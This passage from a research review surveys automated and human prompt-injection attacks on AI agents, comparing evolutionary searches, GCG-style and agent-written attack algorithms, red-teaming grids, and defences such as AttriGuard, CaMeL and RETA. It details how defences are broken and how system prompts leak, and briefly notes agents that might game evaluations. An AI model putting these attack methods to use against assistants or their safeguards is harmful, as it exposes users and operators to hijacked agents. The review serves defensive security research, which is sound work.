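The 100% is harder to compare with the search's 69%. A scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search had only one run per scenario, and more runs would probably have narrowed the gap. The participants saw only a pseudonym for each model, and nobody told them whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

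The effort of people and the search is also hard to match, because people chose how long to spend on each scenario while the search had the same limit for all of them. Participants collectively needed fewer queries, but a person has to write each text by hand, while a program can produce hundreds without supervision.

In the comparison, people found working attacks in nine scenarios where one run of the search found none. A person may therefore still break a defence that survives this search.

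### One attempt or many

Public competitions often report much lower success rates than automated searches. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures are shares of attempts, whereas the search results above are shares of cases broken within up to 800 attempts each. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

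| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. An attacker who gets only one chance at a victim can still test attacks beforehand if they have their own account with the same product. Testing on a different model helps less. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points to significant barriers when attackers move injections between open models and frontier ones.

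The formula overstates the danger if some cases are much harder than others. Suppose half of all cases have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per case break only 43% of cases, and no number of attempts breaks more than half. This kind of variation probably explains why most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving long before 800 queries. Evolutionary attempts also aren't independent, since feedback can improve later candidates, and repeatedly building on a poor candidate can waste many queries.

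Success per attempt also depends on the attackers. In the competition by Nasr and colleagues, 44% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting succeeded, compared with 29% without it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Shorter texts earned more points, so participants who had found a working injection had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it, which would raise the success rate.

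Model developers now routinely use such competitions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan has held its prompt injection arena six times since late 2025, with tasks including coding and computer use.

### How much a success rate depends on the attack

Several teams have since tested defences with evolutionary attackers or closely related methods. Their tests of PIGuard show that results depend strongly on the attack used.

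*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a very small search. Six times, a language model reads the scores of earlier injections, guesses why they failed and writes a new one. The attacker sees only each injection's success rate, and each injection has to work for several user requests. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the search by Nasr and colleagues, with up to 200 queries per case, or 500 in a longer test.

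| Attack on PIGuard | Target model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Static template | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |
| Six new injections, shared across requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |
| Six new injections, shared across requests | GPT-4o mini | 28% |
| Search, 200 queries per case | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% |
| Search, 500 queries per case | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% |
| Search, up to 800 queries per case | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% |

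The tests differ in more than their budgets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of extra queries.

The search's success also depends on the mutator. *Learning to Inject* rebuilt the search by Nasr and colleagues from their description and ran it against GPT-5 Nano on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rebuilt search succeeded in 14% of cases, compared with 37% for reinforcement learning with the same starting model, critic and budget. The paper suggests that the original search did better partly because its mutator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much stronger.

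A stated budget can also be misleading. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a new kind of agent with a genetic search that takes the defence into account and has a stated budget of 100 different candidates. By default, the search stops after six generations of eight candidates, and each generation after the first keeps three from the previous one, so the search can test fewer than 40 different candidates. The median successful search against an undefended GPT-5 Mini took 58 queries, so a search this short would miss many attacks that a longer one finds.

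### Defences that mostly held

AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues designed, did much better than PIGuard. Before the assistant carries out a tool call, AttriGuard reruns that step with a version of the outside text in which a language model has greatly weakened any instructions. If the assistant still proposes the call, the call probably follows from the user's request. If it doesn't, the outside text probably caused the call, and AttriGuard blocks it.

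The team tested this on 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases. The mutator received a description of the defence and a summary of what it had blocked. The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Defence | Static attack | Search, 200 queries | Search, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | 90% |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 7% |

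On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past AttriGuard in 10% of cases. Every successful attack on either model aimed to make the assistant visit a certain web page. Looking something up can seem like a reasonable step in many tasks, so AttriGuard did not block the call.

On Gemini, the search broke AttriGuard in four cases and failed in 57. The successful attacks took a median of 6.5 queries, fewer than those on MELON or PromptArmor, but this median leaves out the failures, so it doesn't mean that AttriGuard is easy to break.

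This search may have been weaker than the original. It broke MetaSecAlign in 25% of cases within 200 queries, while Nasr and colleagues broke it in 96% of theirs, half of them within 37 queries. The smaller budget therefore can't explain the difference, though harder cases could. Either way, AttriGuard's 7% might not hold against the original attack.

AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task. Gemini completed more ordinary tasks with it than without it (67% against 58%), while Llama completed fewer (54% against 60%). The team measured these figures at a more lenient setting than the one it used against the search. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 mini, the stricter setting reduced the share of completed tasks from 71% to 68%.

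*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a defence that trains the model itself to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. The idea is that an attacker can keep rewording the planted text but can't change what the user asked for. Another model generates varied attacks for the training.

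The team tested RETA against six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases per model. The hardest to defend against was an evolutionary search built on OpenEvolve with the settings of Nasr and colleagues. On Qwen3 4B, a small open model, it succeeded in 57.5% of cases without a defence and 7.5% with RETA. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 5% of cases with RETA. RETA slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks the models completed, from 62% to 61% on Qwen and from 49% to 45% on Llama.

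Two details weaken this result. First, 7.5% is three cases out of 40, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Second, the search was not very strong. It failed on 17 of the 40 cases even without a defence, although the team had picked cases that at least one fixed template could break on the undefended model.

RETA's remaining failures show a limit of defences that rely on reasoning. In some, the model correctly described the planted request as untrustworthy but still carried it out. It also made the opposite mistake, refusing to use outside information that the user's task required.

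### A study of leaked system prompts

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) ran a much longer search. The target was a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, such as an authentication token. The attacker wrote ten prompts per round, kept the five best and had a language model rewrite them. It also added some entirely new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and target, with its safety filters off.

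After 25 rounds, no defence had allowed a near-complete leak, although most had let fragments through. The team then continued for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
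| Filtering the output | none in 500 rounds |

The leaks came suddenly, with scores staying near zero for most of a run and then jumping to at least 0.9 out of 1 in a single round. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds (2,000 attacks) would have seen little sign that the two strongest of the failed defences were about to break.

Output filtering is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on it. However, the scorer also looked for exact text from the system prompt, so it could hardly find a leak that the filter had missed. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in encoded or reworded form, both would have overlooked it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The experiment shows that the filter reliably blocks verbatim leaks, but not that the secrets were safe. (Most of the team works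 at Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.)

All the other defences combined, without the output filter, also did better than the paper's headline suggests. Each failed when used alone, but together they leaked only 23 times in a run of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.1. One complete secret is worth 0.3, so none of the 23 replies contained a secret verbatim.

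### Newer models

Deep and colleagues also attacked three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed the three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three, but took 300 rounds to reach its worst score. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have taken longer because it was a stronger target, a weaker attacker or both.

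Some newer models resist static attacks without any added defence. In *AutoDojo*, the static template worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. Any defence added to such a model will look excellent in a static test, even if it contributes nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too close to perfect on commonly used robustness tests for the tests to show further progress. OpenAI responded by training a dedicated attacker model through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, rather than through evolution. No published study appears to have run the full search by Nasr and colleagues against the leading models of late 2026, so the success rates they reported describe models that are more than a year old.

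### Defences that fix the plan in advance

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, which includes CaMeL, IPIGuard and Tool Filter. These systems set the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks who is attending a meeting, the plan might be to open the calendar event and report the names. Instructions hidden in the event cannot then add a step that sends an e-mail.

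In most of the 80 AgentDojo cases, an attack on such a system will fail however good the search is. Nasr and colleagues therefore skipped these defences. They suggest testing them on tasks where the right steps depend partly on what the assistant reads.

Such tasks are also where a fixed plan is least useful. An assistant can't plan how to complete a to-do list that it hasn't opened. He, Zhu and colleagues measured the cost with four static attacks:

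| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attacks, average success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 17% | 11 seconds |
| CaMeL | 38% | 0% | 165 seconds |
| IPIGuard | 74% | 3% | 103 seconds |

IPIGuard is less strict than CaMeL. It lets the assistant use read-only tools that aren't in the plan, which makes the assistant more useful but also gives attackers an opportunity. The assistant did better on ordinary tasks with IPIGuard than with no defence, partly because planning the order of steps stopped Gemini from pausing to ask the user for information such as the current time.

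Fixing the steps isn't enough, because if the user's task includes a payment, the attacker may only need to change the recipient. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of information comes from and restricts how the assistant can use it. ROPE, a newer defence, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payment recipient only if it can trace the detail back to the user. Both can stop an attack regardless of its wording, provided their rules are correct.

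In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. ROPE also resisted attacks well and reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. Some of the researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. Progent, which limits the assistant's tools to those that the user's request seems to need, reduced usefulness no more than ROPE did. The small search got past Progent 8% of the time on GPT-4o mini.

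Ma and colleagues also sorted the user requests by how much they left open. Some requests specified everything, such as a new address to save. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The rest told the assistant to follow the instructions in a document. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the search succeeded in 17% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54% when the action came from a document. When a user tells an assistant to follow a document, a planted instruction looks much like a legitimate one, so a filter has few cues for telling them apart.

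Progent, ROPE and a similar system called DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. On many of the most open requests, Progent and DRIFT did this by allowing only tools that read information, which also prevents the assistant from doing what a legitimate to-do list asks. He, Wang and colleagues left CaMeL and IPIGuard out of their own comparison because current benchmarks can't test this trade-off fairly. A fair test would need tasks that an assistant can complete only by acting on untrusted text, and a scorer that can distinguish using that text properly from following a planted instruction.

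## Can the search invent attack algorithms as well as attack texts?

A search can evolve attack algorithms instead of attack texts. These algorithms are programs that take a target model and a goal and return an adversarial input. A language model writes the programs, but they can run without it.

This matters most when the target model changes, because a text that works on one model may fail on another. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models against versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, then reused the resulting injections on other models. One set of 100 injections succeeded in 91% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but never on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.

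An attacker can rerun an attack algorithm on each new model to find a text that works against it. This requires a new search each time and enough access to the model to run it. The algorithm may also work well only under the conditions in which it evolved.

### Early work on images

Researchers first automated the design of attack algorithms for image classifiers. AutoDA, published in 2022, randomly searched through programs built from a hand-picked set of mathematical operations. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random search with GPT-3.5, which wrote, combined and altered programs over 20 generations of 10 candidates.

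In Guo and colleagues' setup, the attacker sees only the label the classifier gives an image. The attack starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping each step that brings it closer while the label stays wrong. They wrote this loop themselves and evolved only the function that proposes the next step, much as FunSearch evolved only the `priority` function for cap sets. They scored each program by the average distance left across eight images after at most 8,000 queries per image.

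They then tested the best program on 1,000 images. An attack succeeded if the final image was within a set distance of the original.

| Queries per image | Best handmade attack | Evolved attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 14.7% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 65.5% | 80.3% |

The evolved program beat the handmade attacks only at the largest query budget. With fewer queries, it still brought images closer on average than they did, but almost none came within the limit. Selection had rewarded only the distance at the end of a long run, so programs that succeeded early had no advantage.

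In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve and a similar framework to evolve programs that attack perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image, which helps platforms recognise known images. The evolved programs alter one image so that its code matches another's, using only the codes that the hash algorithm returns.

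The score combined the success rate, the number of queries and the image distortion. Evolution improved this score over that of the best tuned starting program by 34% to 41% on three hash algorithms and by 8% on a fourth, PhotoDNA. Much of the gain may have come from fewer queries and less distortion, since Krylov and colleagues describe the success rates only as comparable to or better than those of earlier attacks. They say their results reveal previously unreported vulnerabilities, but *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) had already studied black-box attacks on such algorithms, so evolution may mainly have made a known type of attack more efficient.

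### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

For language models, the usual baseline is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a string of tokens to a prompt and improves the string one token at a time. It tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

Here x is the prompt with the added string, t is the desired output (such as a few words of agreement), and p is the probability that the model produces t. The loss is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.7 when p is 50%.

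Each step works as follows:

1. GCG computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the string. The gradient estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss, and GCG shortlists the most promising tokens for each position.
2. It draws a batch of single-token replacements at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each to find the true loss.
3. It makes the replacement with the lowest loss and starts the next step from the new string.

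The method is greedy because it takes the best replacement it has found without considering later steps. It uses the gradient only to narrow the choice of replacements. A string of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and a typical step tests 512 of them.

An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same but picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues made the open model Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. Such a small change to an algorithm can make a large difference, which is a good reason to search for more such changes.

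### Claudini's search for better algorithms

In March 2026, *Claudini* gave this search to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods and had to devise one with a lower loss. In each round, it read earlier programs and results, wrote a new variant, ran it on a computing cluster and examined the outcome. The team adapted this loop from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, in which a coding agent improves the code that trains a small language model.

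In Claudini, an agent can read every earlier program, and it decides which to build on, which to combine and when to abandon an approach. The agent thus handles both mutation and selection, without the population, parent-selection rule or set mutation and crossover operations of a classical evolutionary algorithm. It can use what it has learned from failures, but no mechanism ensures variety, and researchers have to step in if the agent gets stuck or games the evaluation.

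In the main task, each method searched for a string of 15 tokens that would make a model output ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the loss reflects how well the method searches. Every method had the same budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough to run a model with 7 billion parameters on about 280,000 such strings.

The agent ran 100 experiments on three models in turn, with five targets for each. The final tests used new targets and added two models that the agent had not worked on.

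For comparison, the team tuned the settings of 25 earlier methods with Optuna, a tool for Bayesian optimisation, using 100 trials per method. The agent's sixth version already had a lower training loss than the best of these 2,500 trials. The average losses on new targets, where lower is better, were:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B (new) | Llama 3 8B (new) | Average |
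|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Best earlier method on average, tuned | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The agent's method was clearly better on Qwen and Llama 3. On Llama 2, it did slightly worse than untuned GCG, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. A new algorithm can therefore be better on average without being the best choice for every target.

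The team then used the algorithms for prompt injection against MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore planted instructions. The attacker's goal was to make it print one fixed word. On the version with 70 billion parameters, the best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nine cases. (The paper's first version reported a wider gap, with 56% for the best earlier method.)

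The agent had developed its methods on a different task and unrelated models, so this is good evidence that an attack algorithm can transfer to new tasks and models. The earlier methods also transferred, though less well. The result doesn't expose a new weakness in MetaSecAlign, because the text search by Nasr and colleagues had already broken it in nearly every case without using gradients.

In a separate run, the agent also produced algorithms that got past an open safety classifier more often than earlier methods did.

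### Mostly recombination and tuning

The agent made most of its progress by merging parts of published methods and then adjusting their settings. It began its strongest line of programs by merging two of its own earlier variants, both based on the same published method. It then produced 46 versions of the merged program that differed only in settings such as the learning rate. One of these, version 82, had the lowest loss of the run. At least 87 of the run's 124 versions changed only settings.

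Tuning alone was not enough, since Optuna's tuned versions of the earlier methods did worse than the agent's. This fits the finding by Pelleriti and colleagues that conventional tuning works well once an evolutionary search has found a good program structure. The *Claudini* experiments did not include running Optuna on the agent's merged program, so the agent may have been needed only for the merging.

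The agent's more original ideas were ways to escape when a search stalls, for example by changing some tokens at random. The best version that used them had a training loss of 0.37, worse than version 82's 0.12.

*Claudini* concludes that the agents found no fundamentally new kind of algorithm, but treats this as a lower bound on their ability. The agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a human researcher can try part of an idea and examine why it fails. A setup that allowed such small experiments might lead to more original methods.

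The choice of agent made a large difference. The team repeated the random-target task on Qwen with three other models as the agent:

| Agent | Loss on new targets | Success on MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, without its shortcut | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | not reported |

Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights, did as well as Opus, and somewhat better on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, where it succeeded in 92% of cases against Opus's 84%. GLM-5.1 beat the untuned earlier methods but not the best tuned one. GPT-5.5 beat the best tuned method on the larger MetaSecAlign by only five cases out of 50, which could be chance.

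The team also ran an experiment that started from GCG alone, without the library of other methods. Such a test can show how much an agent depends on the library, but only if the agent can't get the same ideas elsewhere. The researchers had to restart this run because one agent had read another's solutions. Even an isolated agent may remember published methods from its training.

### Should every defence have to withstand this?

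*Claudini* argues that attacks developed by agents should be the minimum that any new defence has to withstand. Its results support stronger testing, since tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss from 4.4 to 3.3. A defence tested only against GCG's default settings has therefore had an easy test. Researchers designing a defence for an open model already have the only access these algorithms need, which is access to the model's weights.

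That need for weights also limits the proposal, because outsiders can't run the algorithms directly on a commercial model whose weights are private. The paper cites this in arguing that publishing the algorithms carries little risk. The test also suits some defences poorly. If a defence consists of ordinary program rules about which tools an assistant may use, those rules provide no gradient to follow, so an attack that depends on gradients could fail even if the rules have an obvious gap.

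Heads of Security, a defence by a team that includes five *Claudini* researchers, shows how the proposal works in practice. It adds learned gates to a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The gates control how much each head draws on trusted and untrusted text. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 50 rounds adapting *Claudini*'s best attack to this defence.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much computation the adapted attack needed to succeed in half the test cases. They also ran black-box attacks using attacker models trained with reinforcement learning. All the results below are for GPT-OSS-20B. SecAlign is the method used to train MetaSecAlign.

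| | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, AgentDojo: operations for 50% success | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| White-box, InjecAgent: operations for 50% success | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Black-box, InjecAgent: highest success rate | 97% | 85% | 10% |

The white-box attack eventually broke half the cases, so Heads of Security would fail a pass-or-fail test. The attack needed about three times as much computation as it did against SecAlign, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had adapted it to Heads of Security and not to SecAlign. The extra computation would hardly stop an attacker who has the weights, because a modern data-centre chip can perform up to roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so even the larger amount would take minutes.

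An attacker without the weights does much worse, but the 10% success rate may make the defence look better than it is. That figure came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker model trained directly against Heads of Security succeeded in only 3% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. When the target model used less reasoning, the highest success rate rose to 36%.

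Reporting how much effort it takes to break a defence therefore makes more sense than requiring that it never breaks. A black-box test should accompany this figure, since the two can give quite different impressions. SecAlign was no better than no defence by the white-box measure.

### Attack programs that need no weights

Agents can also write attack programs that use only a target's replies. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoSynth, a group of agents that attacks chatbots this way. One agent proposes an approach, another turns it into a program, and a third uses the program in a conversation with the target. If the attack fails, the agents can revise the approach or rewrite the code, using the target's replies and a judge model's verdict.

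EvoSynth had an average success rate of 95.9% across seven models, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it succeeded 85.5% of the time. It used at most 180 queries per request, and the methods it was compared with were allowed at least as many. The result shows that rewriting code can work well, but it doesn't show that the programs transfer to new targets, because EvoSynth could keep adapting them to the model it was attacking.

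Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, tested how much it helps to let an agent change the whole program. Their agent edits a program that writes attack prompts, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score rises. This is hill climbing, with the score

S = 0.6 · success + 0.1 · (diversity + novelty + categories + targets)

Diversity measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and novelty is the share of prompts that differ from recent ones. The last two terms are the shares of harm categories and target models on which the program succeeds. Suppose an edit raises success from 70% to 80% but lowers novelty from 90% to 20%. The gain in success adds 0.06 to the score and the drop in novelty subtracts 0.07, so the agent undoes the edit.

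Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the search against GPT-4.1, each for 30 rounds:

| What the agent could change | Average success, rounds 18–30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers and prompt templates | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

As in *Claudini*, adjusting an existing method's numerical settings achieved the least. Letting the agent edit the program freely raised success in the best round by only two points over letting it write new templates, but kept success high for longer. New templates soon produced prompts too similar to earlier ones, while free edits let the agent change how the program built and combined its prompts.

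The programs also produced prompts that worked on other models. Gautam and colleagues collected 200 prompts evolved against four models. On models not used in the search, these prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing collection. Producing this collection and a second one for harder targets cost $116. The prompts were fixed during the test on new models, so it shows that the prompts transfer, but not whether the programs do.

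In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of stored knowledge more directly. Each method first searched for attacks on one set of cases. The team then froze what the method had stored and allowed it one attempt at each new case, with no feedback. The targets were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models. The averages below cover three benchmarks.

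| What the method had stored | Success on new cases |
|---|---|
| Explanations of why attacks worked | 47.0% |
| An attack program, from AutoRISE | 32.8% |
| A bank of starting texts | 32.2% |
| An archive of the best attacks | 31.9% |
| A library of strategies | 30.2% |
| Recipes for rewriting requests | 24.2% |

The program did barely better than the stored texts. The benchmarks' own published attacks, written for these particular cases, averaged 37.0%, more than every method except the one that stored explanations.

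That method, developed by Mao and colleagues, records why an attack works, under what condition, and what evidence would disprove that explanation. It treats an explanation as established only after three confirmations. Part of its lead may come from stronger models, because it searched with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while the other methods used Qwen 3.7 Max.

Success during the search was a poor guide to success on new cases. Removing the component that regularly criticises the stored explanations lowered the method's success rate only from 74.0% to 72.5% during the search, but by 17.8 points on new cases.

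The near tie between programs and texts is consistent with *Claudini*. With a single attempt and no feedback, AutoRISE's program could build a prompt but couldn't search for one that worked on the new case. *Claudini*'s algorithms could test many thousands of strings on each new target, so their advantage depends on having the access and computing power to repeat the search.

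## Can the search map many weaknesses, and does training on them help?

A developer fixing a model needs to know about as many different failures as possible. A search that returns a hundred versions of one trick reveals only one weakness.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, argue that a prompt injection test that leaves out some techniques can make a model look safer than it is, because a model is only as robust as it is against the technique it resists worst. They cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one particular technique, the model held out in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

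### Rainbow Teaming and its successors

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues introduced searches for varied failures in *Rainbow Teaming*. They applied MAP-Elites to a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, so the archive has 100 cells, each with room for one prompt. One cell might hold a prompt about fraud that uses role play. A round works as follows:

1. The search picks a stored prompt at random as the parent. It also picks a different cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
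2. The mutator, a Llama 2 model, rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. The search discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target model answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the place.

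The judge votes several times, with the two answers in both orders, because judge models can favour whichever comes first. Comparing answers also avoids a problem with fixed scales, where a prompt that already has the top score can't score higher.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures don't describe current models.

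The search did better when it could move prompts between cells than when it could mutate them only within their own cells, since a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. The team also searched for trivia questions that a model gets wrong, and filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when the mutator wrote every question from scratch.

Several later systems changed parts of this design. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes Ferret, which ranks new prompts by their estimated effectiveness, and Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of earlier prompts to the archive. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* labels each cell by strategy and text encoding, so defenders can group the failures and decide which to fix first.

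*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves questions that lead a model to give toxic answers, and it does so without a grid. In early versions, a population of fixed size quickly settled on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. Shelar and Desell then let the population grow and kept every prompt whose score was above a small fraction of the current best, so prompts on less successful topics could survive even when one topic scored much higher.

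*NAAMSE*, the framework for testing AI agents, has an explicit rule for when to move on. It starts from more than 128,000 adversarial prompts, grouped by similarity, and scores each failure from 0 to 100:

| Score | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | try a different group of prompts |
| 50 to 79 | try similar prompts |
| 80 to 99 | mutate the prompt |
| 100 | treat the weakness as found and try a different group |

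In a test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full system averaged 80 points per round, compared with 55 for mutation alone and 43 for exploration alone. But each average comes from a single run of ten rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the mutator and the judge.

AutoPI replaces the grid with a published taxonomy of prompt injections, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For every test scenario, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique. It then revises those that failed, using a judge model's diagnosis. Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with other attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

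| Attacker | Techniques that worked at least once, of 34 | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep of the taxonomy | 31 | 43% |
| AutoPI, revising one proven text | 20 | 68% |
| PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies | 22 | 57% |
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 21 | 84% |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios covered only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes had one technique in common. The sweep broke about half as many scenarios but covered ten more techniques. The two versions of AutoPI show the same trade-off within one system, so a tester has to decide whether breaking more scenarios or covering more techniques matters more.

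### Do filled cells measure real coverage?

The number of filled cells depends on how the designers drew the grid. A failure that fits none of their categories has no cell, however serious it is. AutoPI has a related problem, because it builds its injections from the same taxonomy used to measure their variety.

Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in two ways. When they compared the attackers at 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. They also measured how much the texts differed in meaning, without using the taxonomy. When all scenarios were pooled, PIMiner's texts were at least as varied as AutoPI's. AutoPI's were more varied only on scenarios that the benchmark's fixed attack couldn't break. AutoPI's advantage is probably real, but smaller than the counts of 31 and 22 suggest.

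Nearly identical prompts can also fill many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the grid showed fewer distinct weaknesses because the prompts became much more alike. Their overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a standard measure where 1 means complete overlap.

A cell's label can also be wrong. *Rainbow Teaming* files a prompt under the category the mutator was told to aim for, without checking whether the prompt fits. Damianakis and Psounis found that an injection may use a different technique from the one requested, so they labelled the injections after generating them.

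The search can also report successes that are not real. In a *Rainbow Teaming* experiment on cybersecurity, an automatic test counted every prompt in the grid as a success, but human experts accepted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested agents with Go-Explore, a search method that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. One configuration reported 26 findings, of which only five were real attacks.

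Even with correct labels and real successes, a single number doesn't show both how much of the archive is filled and how strong its prompts are. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses two measures, coverage, which is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-score, which is the sum of the toxicity scores of all stored prompts. Suppose one archive fills 90 of 100 cells with prompts that score 0.1 each, and another fills ten cells with prompts that score 0.9 each. Both have a QD-score of 9, but the first has 90% coverage and no strong attacks.

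*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing agents, also measures how evenly its findings are spread. One of its measures is the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories. If category k has nₖ of the N findings, the index is

D = 1 − Σ (nₖ / N)²

Ten findings spread evenly over five categories give an index of 0.8. If six fall into one category and one into each of the other four, the index is 0.6, although both sets cover all five categories.

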